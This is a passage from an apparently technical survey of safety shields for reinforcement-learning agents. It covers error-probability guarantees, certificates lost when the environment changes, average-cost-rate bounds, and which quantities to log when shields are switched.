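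Two further restrictions keep these error probabilities valid. The component that sets the measurements' weights and budget must not have access to their values, and the system must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Without these rules, an agent could measure repeatedly and keep the most favourable results. This risk applies to any shield that re-estimates its intervals from data collected in the same episode, because the agent's choices influence which data it collects.

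The guarantee holds only if the unknown quantities stay constant. If rain halves the braking power during the journey, the system keeps its old bound of 0.8 m/s² because it accepts only tighter ones, and the train keeps a certificate that is now false. A design in which states can't lose their certificates therefore suits an uncertain but fixed environment, and it needs a separate way to detect changes. For a series of different environments, Feng and colleagues start each episode with new bounds and a new budget.

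### Guarantees on the average cost rate

The shield of Kwon and colleagues, which infers hidden parameters such as friction from recent transitions, can stop covering a state during an episode. At each step near a hazard, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and scores each by its predicted distance from the hazard minus a margin for prediction error. The margin adapts to recent errors, so it can widen until no sampled action has a positive score. The shield then takes the action with the highest score. It may use this best-effort rule even when a safe action exists, because the sample may not include one.

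Their theorem bounds the average cost rate, which is the share of steps with a violation over an unlimited run. If the prediction errors stay within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ, this rate is at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

where ε̄ lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for steps without a safe action. If there is a safe action at every step, the bound is δ. Lost states therefore appear in the guarantee, but only through ε̄, for which the theorem gives no value.

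The experiments use a rate of δ = 0.02, which allows an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If violations were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps would be 1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87. Such a guarantee makes sense for a robot that occasionally enters a marked zone and can leave it again, but it is of no use on the ledge, where the first fall ends the episode.

The bound also depends on the margins being well calibrated. The method adjusts them as it observes errors, so they may be too narrow just after the environment changes, when the agent most needs them.

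### What to log

An operator can't calculate the expected excess in advance, because it depends on models that the system hasn't learned yet. It can be estimated from past episodes if the log contains the right entries:

- For every step: the state, the number of steps left, the active shield, V(s), the Q of the chosen action, the budget, and whether the agent was exploring.
- For every switch: V(s) under the old and the new shield, the budget before and after, and the cause of any lost certificate.
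- For every stretch in uncertified states: its length and how it ended, whether in recovery, a violation or the end of the episode.
- For every model set: its error probability and the observations behind it, including any from the current episode.

The running budget is a single number, so the system doesn't have to store the whole history to act on it. Heck and colleagues make the same point about their tally of incurred risk. For the ledge, the entries would look like this:

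| Step | State | Active shield | V(s) | Budget | Action (Q) | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | new, installed on the ledge | 0.1164 | 0.10, raised to 0.1164 | continue (0.1164) | old V(s) 0.08, excess 0.0164 |
| 2 | C | new | 0.06 | 0.06 | careful (0.06) | shortcut (0.10) blocked |
| 3 | D | new | 0 | 0 | none | recovered at step 2 |

Logging the excess reveals problems that counting violations would miss. Suppose the risk per episode is about 0.10 and switches add 0.0033 to it. Over 1,000 episodes, switches would cause about 3 additional violations, but chance alone makes the total vary by 9 or 10 in either direction. The logged excess would still show the effect, because it appears at every such switch whether or not the agent falls.

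Published measurements don't yet show how often an agent loses its certificate when it switches shields. Kwon and colleagues report that their shield was active between 7 and 29 per cent of the time, depending on the robot and the task, but this figure includes every step near a hazard and doesn't separate the steps on which no sampled action passed. They recommend reporting such trigger rates together with failure cases. Heck and colleagues report the violation probability and the share of allowed actions, but their model never changes. Brorholt and colleagues count how often the shield falls back on its tolerance, but they change shields only between episodes.

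Their environments would suit the missing experiment. They have at most 2,000 states, so a program could save the model and the shield at every update, replace the shield at a random step of an episode, and count the states that the old shield covered and the new one doesn't. For each of these states, a model checker could calculate the exact violation probability in the true environment under each response, such as keeping the old shield, taking the least dangerous action or using the intersected model.
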